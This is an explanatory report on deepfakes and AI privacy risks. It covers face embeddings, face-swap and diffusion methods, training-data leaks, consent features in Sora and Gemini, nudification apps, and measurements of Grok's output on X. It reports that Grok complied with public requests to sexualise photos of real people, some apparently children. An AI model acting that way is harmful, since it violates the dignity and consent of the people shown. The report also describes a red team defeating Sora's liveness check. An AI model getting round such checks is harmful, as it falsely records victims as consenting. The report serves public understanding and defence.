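# Deepfakes and the new privacy risks of AI for ordinary people

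## What AI changes about privacy

A deepfake is an image, video or audio recording, made or altered by AI, that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. The word combines "deep learning", the branch of AI used to make such fakes, with "fake". According to the philosopher James Kirkpatrick, it began in 2017 as the name of a Reddit user. Early concern focused on politicians and celebrities, but the same methods work on anyone whose face or voice has been recorded, and AI can also use those recordings for purposes other than making fakes.

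Suppose a parent publicly posts a 30-second video of a birthday party. A child blows out candles, a grandmother talks off camera, and a street is visible through the window. A stranger with the right software could generate a fake, using the child's face or the grandmother's voice as the reference sample (the photograph or recording that a model imitates). The stranger could instead identify the people in the video by comparing the child's face with other photographs online until a name turns up, and perhaps match the street to an address. Or the stranger could infer something that nobody in the video disclosed, such as whether the grandmother's speech shows signs of an illness. Researchers call this kind of guess attribute inference.

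*A LINDDUN-based Privacy Threat Modeling Framework for GenAI* (Liao, Bellemans and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes discriminative models, which predict a target from the features they receive, from generative models, which produce new data resembling the data they learned from. Deepfakes are made with generative models, while identifying people and inferring information about them are mostly done with discriminative ones.

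The harms differ too. A fake harms people because it is false, while identification usually harms them because it is correct, although a mistaken identification can harm an innocent person. Inference can do harm whether it is right or wrong. The law professor Daniel Solove (2024) pointed out in *Artificial Intelligence and Privacy* that a correct guess can expose someone's private life, while a wrong one can lead to a misguided decision about them.

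All three use people's faces or voices as raw material. These are biometric data, meaning data drawn from a person's body or behaviour that can identify them. After a leak, the child can't get a new face the way a bank customer can get a new card.

### How a face or voice becomes numbers

To compare two faces, software first turns each into a list of numbers called an embedding. A detection program finds the face in the picture and marks points such as the corners of the eyes. Another program crops, scales and rotates the picture so that those points sit in standard positions. A neural network, a large mathematical function with settings learned from examples, then converts the cropped picture into a list of fixed length, commonly 128 or 512 numbers. For a voice, software cuts the recording into overlapping slices of a few hundredths of a second and measures the energy of each slice at different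 frequencies. A neural network then combines the measurements from all the slices into one embedding.

Engineers train the network on many recordings of many people, adjusting its settings until recordings of the same person yield similar lists of numbers, called embeddings, and recordings of different people yield dissimilar ones. A single number in the list need not represent a specific feature such as the width of a nose or the pitch of a voice. The network can compute a usable embedding for someone who wasn't in its training data, including a child who has never appeared online before. Some generative models also take an embedding as input to determine whose face or voice they produce.

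The usual measure of likeness between two embeddings, a and b, is their cosine similarity:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The bottom line multiplies their lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result is 1 when both lists point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they are opposite. With two numbers in each list instead of 512, (3, 4) and (4, 3) give 24 / 25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) give 0.

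Whether a similarity of 0.96 or 0.55 counts as a match depends on a threshold that somebody has to choose. Lowering the threshold produces more false matches, where the system reports that pictures of two different people show the same person, while raising it produces more missed matches, especially when a face is blurred or half turned away. No threshold eliminates both errors as long as the scores of same-person pairs and different-person pairs overlap.

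Larger searches also produce more false matches. Suppose a threshold lets through one false match in every 100,000 comparisons of different people. That is a small risk for a phone that compares its holder with one stored face, but a search of the birthday child's face against ten million photographs of other people would return about a hundred wrong faces. Raising the threshold until only one comparison in ten million gives a false match would cut that to about one, but would also lose some true matches.

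For attribute inference, researchers often report accuracy as the area under the curve (AUC). The curve plots the share of true cases a classifier catches against the share of other cases it wrongly flags, as the threshold for flagging changes. The area under it is the chance that the classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose two people with an illness score 0.9 and 0.6, and two people without it score 0.7 and 0.3. The ill person scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of an ill and a healthy person, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect classifier gives 1. The share of flagged people who are actually ill depends on the threshold and on how common the illness is, neither of which the AUC reflects, so an AUC of 0.75 does not mean that three in four of them are ill.

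### Which of the risks are new

Explaining what AI changes about privacy requires an account of what privacy was before it, and lawyers had argued over that for a century. *Distinguishing Privacy Law* (Angel and Calo, 2024) recalls some of the proposed definitions: a right "to be let alone", control over information about oneself, and a limit on other people's access to the self. *A Taxonomy of Privacy* (Solove, 2006) instead set out to identify privacy problems. In *Against Privacy Essentialism* (2026), Solove explained this approach using the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that games share no single feature, only overlapping resemblances. Solove's reasoning was that the same is true of the things people call privacy problems.

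The taxonomy sorts sixteen privacy problems into four groups. Information collection covers surveillance and interrogation. Information processing covers aggregation (combining scattered facts about a person), identification, insecurity, secondary use (using data for a purpose it wasn't collected for) and exclusion (keeping people in the dark about their own data). Information dissemination, the largest group, covers breach of confidentiality, disclosure, exposure, increased accessibility, blackmail, appropriation and distortion. Invasion covers intrusion and decisional interference (meddling in someone's private choices).

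In *Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More! A Taxonomy of AI Privacy Risks*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2024) used this list as a baseline from before modern AI and examined how AI had affected each item. They drew on AIAAIC, a public database of AI incidents documented by journalists. In August 2023 it held 1,049 cases, 364 of them labelled as privacy cases. The researchers removed the labelled cases that involved no AI or no privacy risk to users, which left 310. They then read a random tenth of the unlabelled cases and found 11 more, for a total of 321 incidents between 2012 and 2023. Two coders independently assigned risks to a shared set of incidents and agreed closely, and one of them then coded the rest.

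Twelve kinds of risk came out of this, and one incident could involve several.

| Risk | Incidents (of 321) | Effect of AI, according to Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 160 | Exacerbated |
| Surveillance | 150 | Exacerbated |
| Exclusion | 149 | Exacerbated |
| Identification | 124 | Created new types |
| Aggregation | 49 | Created new types |
| Disclosure | 45 | Both |
| Secondary use | 39 | Exacerbated |
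| Physiognomy | 27 | Created (new category) |
| Increased accessibility | 23 | Exacerbated |
| Distortion | 20 | Created new types |
| Exposure | 17 | Created new types |
| Insecurity | 17 | Exacerbated |

Lee and colleagues say AI "created" a privacy risk when it was a fundamental enabler of that risk, as with deepfake pornography. They say AI "exacerbated" a risk when the root cause lay elsewhere and AI increased the scale, scope, frequency or intensity. Governments watched travellers long before face recognition, for instance, but South Korea's justice ministry tried to build a screening system on photographs of more than 100 million foreign visitors. The ministry would have had little reason to gather so many photographs without software to sift through them.

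AI created or worsened a risk in 298 of the 321 incidents, or 92.8%. An incident counts toward that figure if AI changed at least one of its risks, even if it did not change the others. Adding up the paper's counts gives 820 risk labels across the 321 incidents, and for 133 of those labels, about one in six, AI made no meaningful difference. More than half of the 133 are cases of exclusion, where a company used people's data without telling them and would have wronged them just as much without AI.

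The line between "created" and "exacerbated" risks is also less clear than the table suggests. The paper's method section gives identification from low-quality images as an example of an exacerbated risk, but its results list the same ability as a created one. Solove himself leans away from the headline, describing AI's privacy problems as "often not new", though he says AI mixes them in new ways and can take them to unprecedented levels. The distinction may make little difference to someone whose face a company such as Clearview AI can match to a name. It matters more to lawmakers, who can extend an existing rule to cover an exacerbated risk but may have no rule for a created one.

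Physiognomy is the only category that Lee and colleagues had to add to Solove's list. The word comes from the discredited belief that a person's outward features reveal their character, and the paper uses it for AI that infers personality, social or emotional traits from physical attributes, as in the studies that tried to predict sexual orientation from photographs. The paper separates physiognomy from aggregation because aggregation mostly combines factual records, such as purchases, over which people have some awareness and control, while physiognomy draws unfounded conclusions from features that people cannot control. The practice is old, but AI made it possible to learn a correlation between any face or voice and any label, and to sell the result as a measurement.

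This evidence covers only harms that somebody noticed and a journalist reported. If a parent never learns that a stranger ran the birthday video through a face search, or an applicant never learns that software scored their voice, the database has no record of it. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their data do not represent every possible risk. Their count also misses incidents within the database. They found a privacy risk in 11 of the 69 unlabelled cases they read, and the same rate among the other 616 would mean about a hundred more incidents.

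So the table is a poor guide to how common each harm is, especially for fakes, because the data end in August 2023. For example, they include no cases of blackmail with fabricated material, though the authors expected that such cases might appear.

### Whether a fake can violate privacy

A forged nude of a real person reveals nothing true about that person's body. If privacy means control over facts about oneself, it is hard to say which fact the person has lost control of. Lundgren (2025), in *Can Deepfakes Violate an Individual's Moral Right to Privacy?*, calls the question of whether false information can violate a moral right to privacy "often ignored but still highly contentious".

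Koplin and Bhatia (2026), in *Why Deepfake Porn Harms Victims Even Though It's Not Really Them*, argue that deepfake porn may not violate privacy. On their account, sexual privacy protects information particular to a person, such as identifying details of their body or their sexual history, and a generic guess about what is under someone's clothes contains no such information. They add that treating the images as revealing makes matters worse for victims, because it endorses the fantasy that deepfake apps sell. They still hold that making the images is wrong.

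If it is a wrong of another kind, defamation is an obvious candidate. George argues that deepfake pornography qualifies as a defamatory false statement of fact, because it looks like a real photograph and purports to show the victim's true body and private life. The argument is persuasive for a fake that passes as real, but much weaker for one labelled "AI-generated", since viewers who know the picture is fabricated have not received a false statement about anyone. The labelled fake still harms its victim, however. According to Mahr (2026), in *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power*, a growing body of scholarship places the central harm in making and circulating the images without consent, whether or not they deceive anyone. This can be called a harm to dignity, because other people have turned a person into sexual material without asking. Benn (2025), in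 *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent*, reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that consent is necessary whenever someone uses a person, their likeness or their photograph to make pornography.

One argument for keeping the word "privacy" is that privacy law dealt with falsehoods before AI. Solove's taxonomy includes distortion, the spreading of false or misleading information about a person. *A Taxonomy of Privacy*, a chart by Enterprivacy Consulting Group, gives the example of a creditor who reports a paid bill as unpaid. American law also has a privacy claim called false light, which covers publicity that portrays someone falsely in a way a reasonable person would find highly offensive. Losavio (2025) applies this claim to AI fakes.

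Angel and Calo doubt that such a broad notion of privacy helps. They write that misinformation may involve privacy but rests on different values, and that a sceptical court may undervalue a misclassified harm. Solove replies that narrow definitions do more damage, and cites a 2021 Supreme Court case as evidence. The credit agency TransUnion had wrongly labelled people as terrorists in their files. The Court found that people whose files TransUnion had not yet shared with anyone else had suffered no concrete injury and so could not sue.

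Much of the dispute eases if we separate the material used to make a fake from the fake itself. The fake is false, and there Koplin and Bhatia have a strong point about bodies, but the material is real. Whoever clones the grandmother's voice has taken something particular to her and used it for a purpose she never agreed to. In Solove's terms, this is secondary use and appropriation (using someone's identity for another's ends). Lee and colleagues merged appropriation and distortion because the two always occurred together in the incidents they studied. Keeping them apart seems better for the people affected, because a label or a correction can undo the false belief but not the taking of the face or voice. False light also requires publicity, which a cloned voice on a single phone call to one relative lacks.

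## How photographs become fake images and videos of a person

The earliest deepfake programs needed hundreds of pictures of a person to fake their face. Current ones need only one, because developers now do nearly all of the training beforehand on pictures of other people. Taking a photo out of an AI company's training data therefore does little to prevent fakes.

### Swapping one face for another

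The program that gave deepfakes their name in 2017 replaced the face in an existing video and left the rest of the footage alone. *The Creation and Detection of Deepfakes* (2020) describes its design, which joins one encoder to two decoders. An encoder is a neural network that squeezes a picture into a short list of numbers, and a decoder is a network that rebuilds a picture from such a list. Suppose Tom appears in the video and somebody wants to give him Sara's face. Training adjusts the shared encoder E and the two decoders until, for every cropped picture of either person,

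D_Sara(E(picture of Sara)) ≈ the same picture of Sara

D_Tom(E(picture of Tom)) ≈ the same picture of Tom

The encoder has to serve both decoders, so it tends to record what the two faces have in common, such as the angle of the head, the expression and the light. Each decoder supplies the features of its own person. To make the fake, the software encodes a frame of Tom and gives the result to Sara's decoder:

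fake = D_Sara(E(picture of Tom))

That decoder can only draw Sara, so it draws her with Tom's expression. The software then blends her face into the frame.

Sara's decoder learns about her from her pictures alone, so it needs many of them. In *DeepFakes* (2018), researchers used about 200 video frames of each person for a low-quality swap, which took four hours of training on a data-centre graphics processor. A better version used about 400 frames and took about twelve hours. They sampled the video at four and eight frames a second respectively, so about 50 seconds of footage could supply either set. Even in 2018, then, the work of making a swap probably protected private people more than a shortage of pictures did.

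Estimates of the work needed to make a face swap vary with the quality wanted. To compare the face-swapping program DeepFaceLab with others, its developers capped training at about three hours on one consumer graphics card and used a lightweight mode that produces faces 96 pixels wide (*DeepFaceLab*, 2020). *OGAN* (2020) estimates that training a model with another popular program takes several days on high-end processors. Users also needed real technical expertise, according to The Decoder's *The long-predicted deepfake dystopia has arrived with Sora 2*. The results were often blurry or flickering, and a hand passing in front of the face could spoil them.

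Part of the softness came from the training goal. If a network can't determine which of two neighbouring pixels an eyelash belongs on, a grey smear across both gives the smallest average error. Generative adversarial networks, which the computer scientist Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, discourage smears by training two networks against each other. A generator makes pictures, and a discriminator estimates which pictures in a mix of real and generated ones are real. Training adjusts each network in response to the other's successes. Since real photographs contain few smears, the generator does better by placing a sharp eyelash on one pixel. In a face swap, the decoder acts as the generator.

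Adversarial training made fakes sharper but did not reduce the number of images needed. The 2018 experiment used it and still needed hundreds of frames. The number fell when developers trained one network on many people and supplied the new face as an input. The networks in *FSGANv2* (2022) took up to two days to train on eight data-centre processors, but could then swap faces they had never been trained on. By then the method had reached consumers. *Robust Deepfake On Unrestricted Media* (2022) lists several phone apps for people without technical knowledge, including Zao, a Chinese app from 2019 that used one photograph to put a user's face into film clips.

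### Generating a whole picture from noise

A face swap needs footage of somebody else to paste the face into. Diffusion models, which power most current image generators, make the whole picture and so remove that limit. In training, software takes a picture x and mixes it with random noise ε:

z = a × x + b × ε, where a² + b² = 1

The noise level t sets a and b. At the lowest level z is almost entirely picture, and at the highest it is almost entirely noise. A neural network N receives the noisy picture z, the level t and a condition c (usually a caption), and estimates the noise. Training makes this quantity as small as possible over many pictures, noise samples and noise levels:

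average of |ε − N(z, t, c)|²

If a pixel has a brightness of 0.5, a is 0.8, b is 0.6 and the noise is −1, the noisy pixel is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. If the network estimates the noise as −0.9, its squared error is 0.01. Subtracting b times the estimated noise and dividing by a gives (−0.2 + 0.54) / 0.8 = 0.425, which is close to the original 0.5. To get this close, the network has to use the surrounding pixels and what it has learned about how pictures usually look.

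The software generates a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little of the estimated noise at a time, often over dozens of steps. Many recent models predict a closely related quantity instead of the noise, and most work on a compressed version of the picture to save computing time, but the basic process is the same.

The condition c, which can be a caption or a face, lets the user control what the picture shows. Without it, the process still produces a plausible picture, but the user cannot choose which. The network was trained on pictures with captions, so it learned which noise estimates fit "a child blowing out candles" and which fit a street at night. Many systems estimate the noise twice, once with the caption and once without it, and then exaggerate the difference so that the picture follows the caption more closely.

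### From a few pictures to one

A model guided only by captions can draw a grandmother, but not the particular one in the birthday video. One remedy is fine-tuning, which trains the finished model a little further on pictures of her, each captioned with a rare word, until that word produces her likeness. *No Way To Steal My Face* (2026), a paper on altering photographs to block such copying, lists several variants. The best known is DreamBooth, which Google researchers published in 2022 and which typically used three to five pictures. Fine-tuning is much quicker than training a face swap, but someone still has to repeat it for every new person. With so few pictures, the model may also learn incidental details, such as her kitchen wallpaper, and reproduce them in every scene.

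Later methods skip the extra training. In the usual design, described in *DVI* (2025), a face recognition network turns the reference photograph into an embedding, and a small add-on network translates the embedding into a form that the diffusion model accepts as a condition. Developers train the add-on once, on a large collection of faces. After that, the system works with "just a single input image", as *PSTF-AttControl* (2025) puts it. The system in *FaceSnap* (2026) also uses one reference image and a single run of the model, with a component that predicts where the features of that face would lie in other poses. The user only has to supply a photograph and a sentence.

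By 2019, two years after the first deepfakes, one photograph was enough to put a person's face into existing footage. Placing a person in an entirely new scene took a handful of photographs in 2022, but only one in systems published in 2023 and early 2024, such as IP-Adapter and InstantID. The papers from 2025 and 2026 mostly try to improve the likeness, since one photograph is already enough.

An embedding that is good for recognising people discards much of what a photograph shows. *DVI* lists skin detail and lighting among the losses, which make the results look uniform. *Training for Identity, Inference for Controllability* (2025) compares several systems by the cosine similarity between embeddings of the generated face and the reference. Some scored low on likeness, others struggled when the prompt asked for a change of style or an object covering part of the face, and two occasionally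 left the person out. A fake can score high on this measure and still lack a person's scar, because the recognition network may ignore scars.

A single photograph leaves things out. If it shows a grandmother from the front with her mouth closed, the model has to invent her profile and her teeth. Her daughter might notice if these are wrong, but a stranger looking at a small picture on a phone has nothing to compare it with. Nudification models similarly invent the body under the clothes.

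Users can also alter a person's face instead of copying it exactly. *Latent-Identity Tuning in Text-to-Image Personalization Models* (2026) describes systems that store a face as a set of separate numerical units, some of them tied to particular parts of the face. By changing these units directly, researchers could alter a person's appearance consistently across all the pictures the model then generated.

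### Video and live calls

Video generators apply the same process to a whole clip. They remove noise from many frames together to keep a face consistent from one frame to the next. The user can supply a photograph as the opening frame or as a guide to someone's appearance.

By late 2026, turning a photo into a speaking character was an ordinary consumer feature. Google's video editor could do it with one uploaded photo, although the user had to pick one of the editor's existing voices (Mehta, 2026, *Creating your own avatar in Google Vids just got a lot easier*). Several companies compete in AI video. In September 2025, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released Sora 2, a video model with synchronised sound whose realism caused wide alarm. When OpenAI decided to close it six months later, its top version ranked 19th on one public leaderboard, well behind models from ByteDance, Kling, xAI and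 Google, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*.

Physically impossible movement used to be a common sign of a fake video. Emmanuelle Saliba, who leads investigations at the security firm GetReal, told Fast Company Middle East that such visual inconsistencies were disappearing "model after model".

A live call is harder to fake because the software has to finish each frame before the next one is due. In 2022, *FSGANv2* could make a still face copy someone's movements at about 30 frames a second on one data-centre processor, which is fast enough for a normal video call. It swapped faces at only about 10 frames a second, which looks jerky. Diffusion models work in repeated steps and are even slower unless developers cut the number of steps, so live fakes have tended to rely on face-swapping networks that need only one pass per frame.

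The best evidence of progress since then comes from a test in autumn 2025. Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, got past a check in OpenAI's Sora app that was meant to confirm that a real person was in front of the camera. Ostrovsky (2025) reported in *OpenAI's Sora Underscores the Growing Threat of Deepfakes* that the company succeeded with every person it tried to impersonate. Its chief executive, Ben Colman, said anybody could do this with "completely off-the-shelf tools".

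A fraudster on a video call has to do nearly the same thing, but the test is limited evidence about private people. The researchers impersonated executives and entertainers using footage from interviews and earnings calls, which most people don't have online. An automated check is also short, whereas a relative might talk for ten minutes and ask questions. In 2026, a brief live fake of an ordinary person is probably feasible. It is less certain that one made from a single photograph would fool someone who knows the person well during a long conversation.

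### Training data and reference samples

A person's photograph can enter a generative model in two ways. Developers may include it in the training data, the millions or billions of examples they use to set the model's parameters, usually long before anyone wants to fake that person. Someone who does want a fake can also give the photograph to the finished model as a reference sample. The 2017 program used the same pictures for both purposes, which may be why people still confuse them.

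Image generators can reproduce photographs from their training data. Carlini and colleagues showed this in 2023 with Stable Diffusion, a generator that anyone could download. They picked the 350,000 training images with the most duplicates, generated 500 pictures from the caption of each, and found near-copies of about a hundred of the originals, many of them photographs of recognisable people. That is roughly one in 3,500, among the images most likely to be reproduced. The risk is much smaller for a family photo that occurs only once in the training data, although later researchers recovered training images without the captions by fine-tuning the model.

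Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, looked for personal information in DataComp CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion captioned images from web snapshots taken between 2014 and 2022. Users had downloaded CommonPool and its smaller subsets more than two million times. The researchers took a random thousandth of the collection, 12.8 million samples, used software to flag possible personal information, and inspected flagged items by hand. They found credit card and passport numbers, and estimated that the full collection contains at least 136,000 images of people's résumés.

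The curators had tried to protect people by blurring faces, but according to Hong and colleagues, the blurring software missed at least 100 million images of real human faces, a little under 1% of the collection. Anyone who downloads the images can also turn the blurring off. The curators published the coordinates of each detected face for the download program to use in blurring, and the same coordinates could just as easily be used to extract the faces.

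Few companies disclose their training data, so it is unclear whether any have trained commercial products on CommonPool. But it overlaps heavily with LAION-5B, an older collection whose subsets were used to train Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen. People who want to be removed from such a collection first have to know that they are in it. When someone found their own medical records in LAION-5B and asked for their removal, one of its creators replied that the website hosting the images was responsible. This was true in a narrow sense, because the collection consisted of links and captions. Deleting the images from the website would stop later users from downloading them, but would not remove the copies that others had already made.

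Removing a child's pictures from training collections does little to prevent fakes, which depend on who can get a clear photograph of the child. Suppose the parent who posted the birthday video gets every frame removed from every collection. A company that then trains a new model loses a few examples out of billions, and the model still learns what faces look like from everyone else's pictures. A stranger who saved the video can still give the model a frame as a reference sample, because the face recognition network doesn't need to have seen the child in training. Models that people have already downloaded don't change. Removal does reduce the risk of leaks, and it matters to people who object to companies using their pictures without asking.

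Training data contains so many captioned pictures of celebrities that a model can learn to draw them when given only a name. Some developers therefore block well-known names.

### Features that ask for consent

A company can try to control where the reference sample comes from. OpenAI did this in the Sora app, a social network for AI videos that it launched on September 30, 2025. Users who wanted to appear in videos had to record themselves in the app, which produced a reusable likeness that OpenAI called a "cameo" and later a "character". According to Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025), they had to follow a series of instructions so that the app could authenticate them. The app scanned their faces and ran the liveness check that Reality Defender later bypassed.

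In *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), OpenAI promised that only the person shown could decide who used their likeness, and that they could withdraw permission at any time. It also promised that they could see and delete any video containing their likeness, including drafts made by others. According to the *Sora 2 System Card*, OpenAI also restricted uploads of all videos and of photos showing realistic people. Without the restriction on photos, a stranger could have uploaded someone's photograph and skipped the face scan.

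Reality Defender got past the liveness check in less than 24 hours. OpenAI replied that the researchers had "built a sophisticated deepfake system", while Colman said "any smart 10th grader" could work out the tools. Both sides had commercial reasons for their descriptions, but they agree that the check failed. When a consent check accepts a fake, the app records the victim as having agreed, which in that respect is worse than having no check.

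Other users bypassed the check and made videos of Martin Luther King Jr., Michael Jackson and the children's television host Mister Rogers, and of the living actor Bryan Cranston, who had not consented. The model had probably learned these faces in training and needed only a description to reproduce them. AP (2026) reported that OpenAI cracked down on fakes of public figures only after an outcry from families and an actors' union. MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025) describes the joint statement on protecting voices and likenesses that the company issued in October 2025 with Cranston, the union and talent agencies. A private person whose classmates misuse a photograph has no union or agency to negotiate for them.

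On March 23, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) that users could make videos from photos of family and friends after declaring that the people shown had agreed. OpenAI said it applied stricter limits to these videos than to characters, and still stricter limits to images of children. But the change created the weakest point in Sora's consent safeguards. The person in the photograph no longer had to do anything, so a stranger willing to make a false declaration could get past the consent step.

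This arrangement barely had time to be tested. OpenAI announced the closure of Sora the next day and shut the app on April 26, according to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, where it also promised to permanently delete users' data after any final export period. A spokesperson quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026) gave the reasons as growing demand for computing power and a shift towards robotics research, not consent. In October the company was negotiating to hand Sora to a startup that would sell it as a tool for filmmakers, according to 杨 (2026), *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora*, which cites an article in The Information.

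Google adopted a similar approach. Paying users of its Gemini app created an avatar by turning their heads from side to side and reading out random numbers (Sharma, 2026, *Google's wild Gemini tool that creates a talking, moving AI clone*). The numbers presumably make it harder to submit an old recording of someone else. Google requires users to be at least 18 and puts an invisible watermark in the videos. Since October, users have been able to share their avatars with friends (Priyadarshini, 2026, *Google makes Gemini's AI avatars social*). Google warns in *Create and use an avatar in Gemini Apps* that withdrawing permission stops a friend from making new images and videos but does not delete the old ones.

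In November 2026, Google made avatars that require a selfie and a voice recording free for everyone in its video editor, Vids (Google, 2026). It also began letting business users make avatars from a single uploaded photo, with paying personal subscribers to follow. The steps Mehta lists for this option don't include turning one's head or reading numbers. Google may run checks that users don't see, but the listed steps don't require the uploader to be the person in the photo.

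## Sexual images made from ordinary photographs

Nudification means using AI to turn a clothed photograph of a real person into a nude or sexual image. The software usually keeps the face and setting and generates a new body. The photograph doesn't show the skin under the clothes, so the model generates it based on what it learned from pictures of other people. The person's visible build and skin tone guide the result, but it would reproduce a hidden scar or birthmark only by chance.

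Current models can make a sexual image from almost any single photograph, almost regardless of what the victim is wearing. *Digital Exploitation* (He and Billen, 2025) notes that offenders no longer need an explicit image to exploit someone. In Tennessee, three teenagers are suing over sexual images made with the chatbot Grok. They say abusers used high school yearbook and homecoming photos of one of them, according to *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

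Viewers associate the invented body with the victim because the face is real. Thorn (2025), a nonprofit that works against the sexual exploitation of children, found that 84% of the young people it surveyed think deepfake nudes harm the person shown. Their reasons included that the images affect victims emotionally, damage their reputations, and look real enough that viewers believe they are authentic.

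### From forums to apps

In 2018, Reddit closed the group that gave deepfakes their name, and a website called MrDeepFakes took over much of its role. The site hosted videos and had a forum where people could pay other members to make them to order. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) cites academic research that found 43,000 sexual deepfake videos of 3,800 people on the site at its peak in 2023. Many of these people were public figures. The site shut down in May 2025 after a company it depended on withdrew its services.

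At first, anyone who wanted a fake sexual image of a neighbour had to learn the software or pay someone who knew it. Nudification apps removed most of that effort. The user only has to upload a photograph and, on many apps, buy credits. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) cites investigations that found more than 100 such apps in Apple's and Google's app stores. According to He and Billen, Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, counted more than 100 nudification websites with millions of visitors a month.

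The forums still exist. Medeiros and colleagues analysed 282,154 comments on an anonymous message board and 78,308 posts and comments on Reddit, all from June to November 2025. Technically skilled users gathered on the message board, where people shared 156 add-on files that adapt an image generator to the likeness of a particular person. The files targeted 141 female celebrities. On Reddit, the researchers found links to 54 commercial apps, many of them in promotional posts. Newcomers to the message board often learned from regulars who wrote guides and answered questions, and the researchers linked these regulars to 56% of the cases in which a newcomer began making images.

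Even with an app, a person who wanted to humiliate someone publicly had to find a tool, obtain a picture of the target, generate the fake in private and post it somewhere else, according to *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026). At the end of 2025, one chatbot let users do all four in a single public message.

### Grok on X

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, has an account on Musk's social network, X. Anyone can mention the account under a post, and Grok replies publicly in the same thread. In late December 2025, X added a button for editing pictures. According to PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025), any user could type a request to change any image on the site and get the altered version in seconds. X did not notify the person whose picture it was or offer a way to opt out.

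On December 31, Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini, and requests to undress other people surged. Conger and colleagues reported in The New York Times that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between that day and January 8, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

Most people who called on Grok did so under somebody else's post. In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 messages mentioning Grok from December 25 to January 1. Of the messages that were replies, 97.5% came from someone other than the original poster. Bouchaud also describes teenagers, most of them girls, who posted pictures of themselves and asked Grok for harmless edits, such as turning them into ballerinas. Men then replied with sexual or degrading requests about the same pictures, and Grok complied.

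Few viewers can have mistaken these images for real photographs, since Grok's own account posted them directly below the requests. The images still harmed the people in them. "Immediately delete this," one woman wrote on January 5 about a sexualised picture of herself. She objected that she had not given permission, which supports the philosophers who argue that such images are wrong because consent is missing, not because they deceive anyone.

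X first restricted the feature on January 9 (January 8 in the Times account), limiting Grok's image generation on the site to paying subscribers. The reasoning was that a subscriber with a credit card on file would be easier to identify. Henry Ajder, a British deepfake expert, told Nolan (*Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*, 2026) that people can easily give false details and use temporary payment methods. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator who has a child with Musk and whom users had targeted, said many of the accounts involved were already paying.

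On January 14, X announced a second restriction, saying it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis, even for paying users. According to Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, X would also block all users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear wherever that is illegal. Both promises concerned Grok on X, but Grok also has its own app and website, where users can make images in private.

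### How many images Grok made

Three groups examined Grok's output from those weeks: the Times, AI Forensics, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit that Musk sued in 2023 over its research on X.

| Source | Images examined | What counted | Share | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | Random sample of 20,000 from eleven days starting December 29 | People of any sex or age in sexual poses or situations, or in underwear, swimwear or similar | 65% | About 3 million |
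| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 from January 1 to 7 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% | At least 1.8 million |
| Bouchaud | 20,000 from December 25 to January 1 | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis | 53% | None given |

CCDH's totals come from simple scaling. Its sample contained 12,995 images classed as sexualised and 101 classed as sexualised images of likely children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Grok had made about 4.6 million images in the period, so

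12,995 / 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 3 million

101 / 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 23,000

Each image in the sample therefore represents about 230 others, so a few more or fewer images of children in the sample would noticeably change the second total. For a rare kind of image, the typical chance variation in a count is roughly its square root, which is about 10 for the 101 images of children. The usual 95% range extends 1.96 times that far in each direction, from 81 to 121 images, or roughly 19,000 to 28,000 when scaled up. The same calculation for all sexualised images gives a range of only about 1% either side of 3 million.

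These ranges cover only random sampling error, and other errors may be larger. CCDH used an AI tool to classify the images. If the tool mistook an adult for a child in one in a thousand of the sexualised images, it would add about 13 images to the 101 unless a person caught the mistakes. When Fontana and colleagues studied Grok later in the year, their software flagged 2,643 conversations in which Grok seemed to have made a sexual image of a real person on request, and a human reviewer rejected 42% of them. That was a harder judgement than whether someone is wearing a swimsuit, so CCDH's error rate was probably lower. Bouchaud checked 100 images by hand and found similar proportions to the software's.

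The gap between 3 million and 1.8 million comes mostly from different definitions. CCDH counted men and children as well as women, and its category includes images of people in ordinary swimsuits. The Times counted only women and chose a conservative figure. The Times also had a slightly lower total, 4.4 million images instead of 4.6 million, but applying its 41% to CCDH's total would still give only 1.9 million. The size of the Times sample makes little difference, because 20,000 images were already enough to estimate a share near one half.

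The AI Forensics sample mostly covers days before the surge, and Bouchaud does not claim it represents anything beyond the images collected. A manual check found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire, compared with the 101 that CCDH found in a sample of the same size. Different dates and definitions may explain the gap, but it is another reason to treat the 23,000 as a rough figure.

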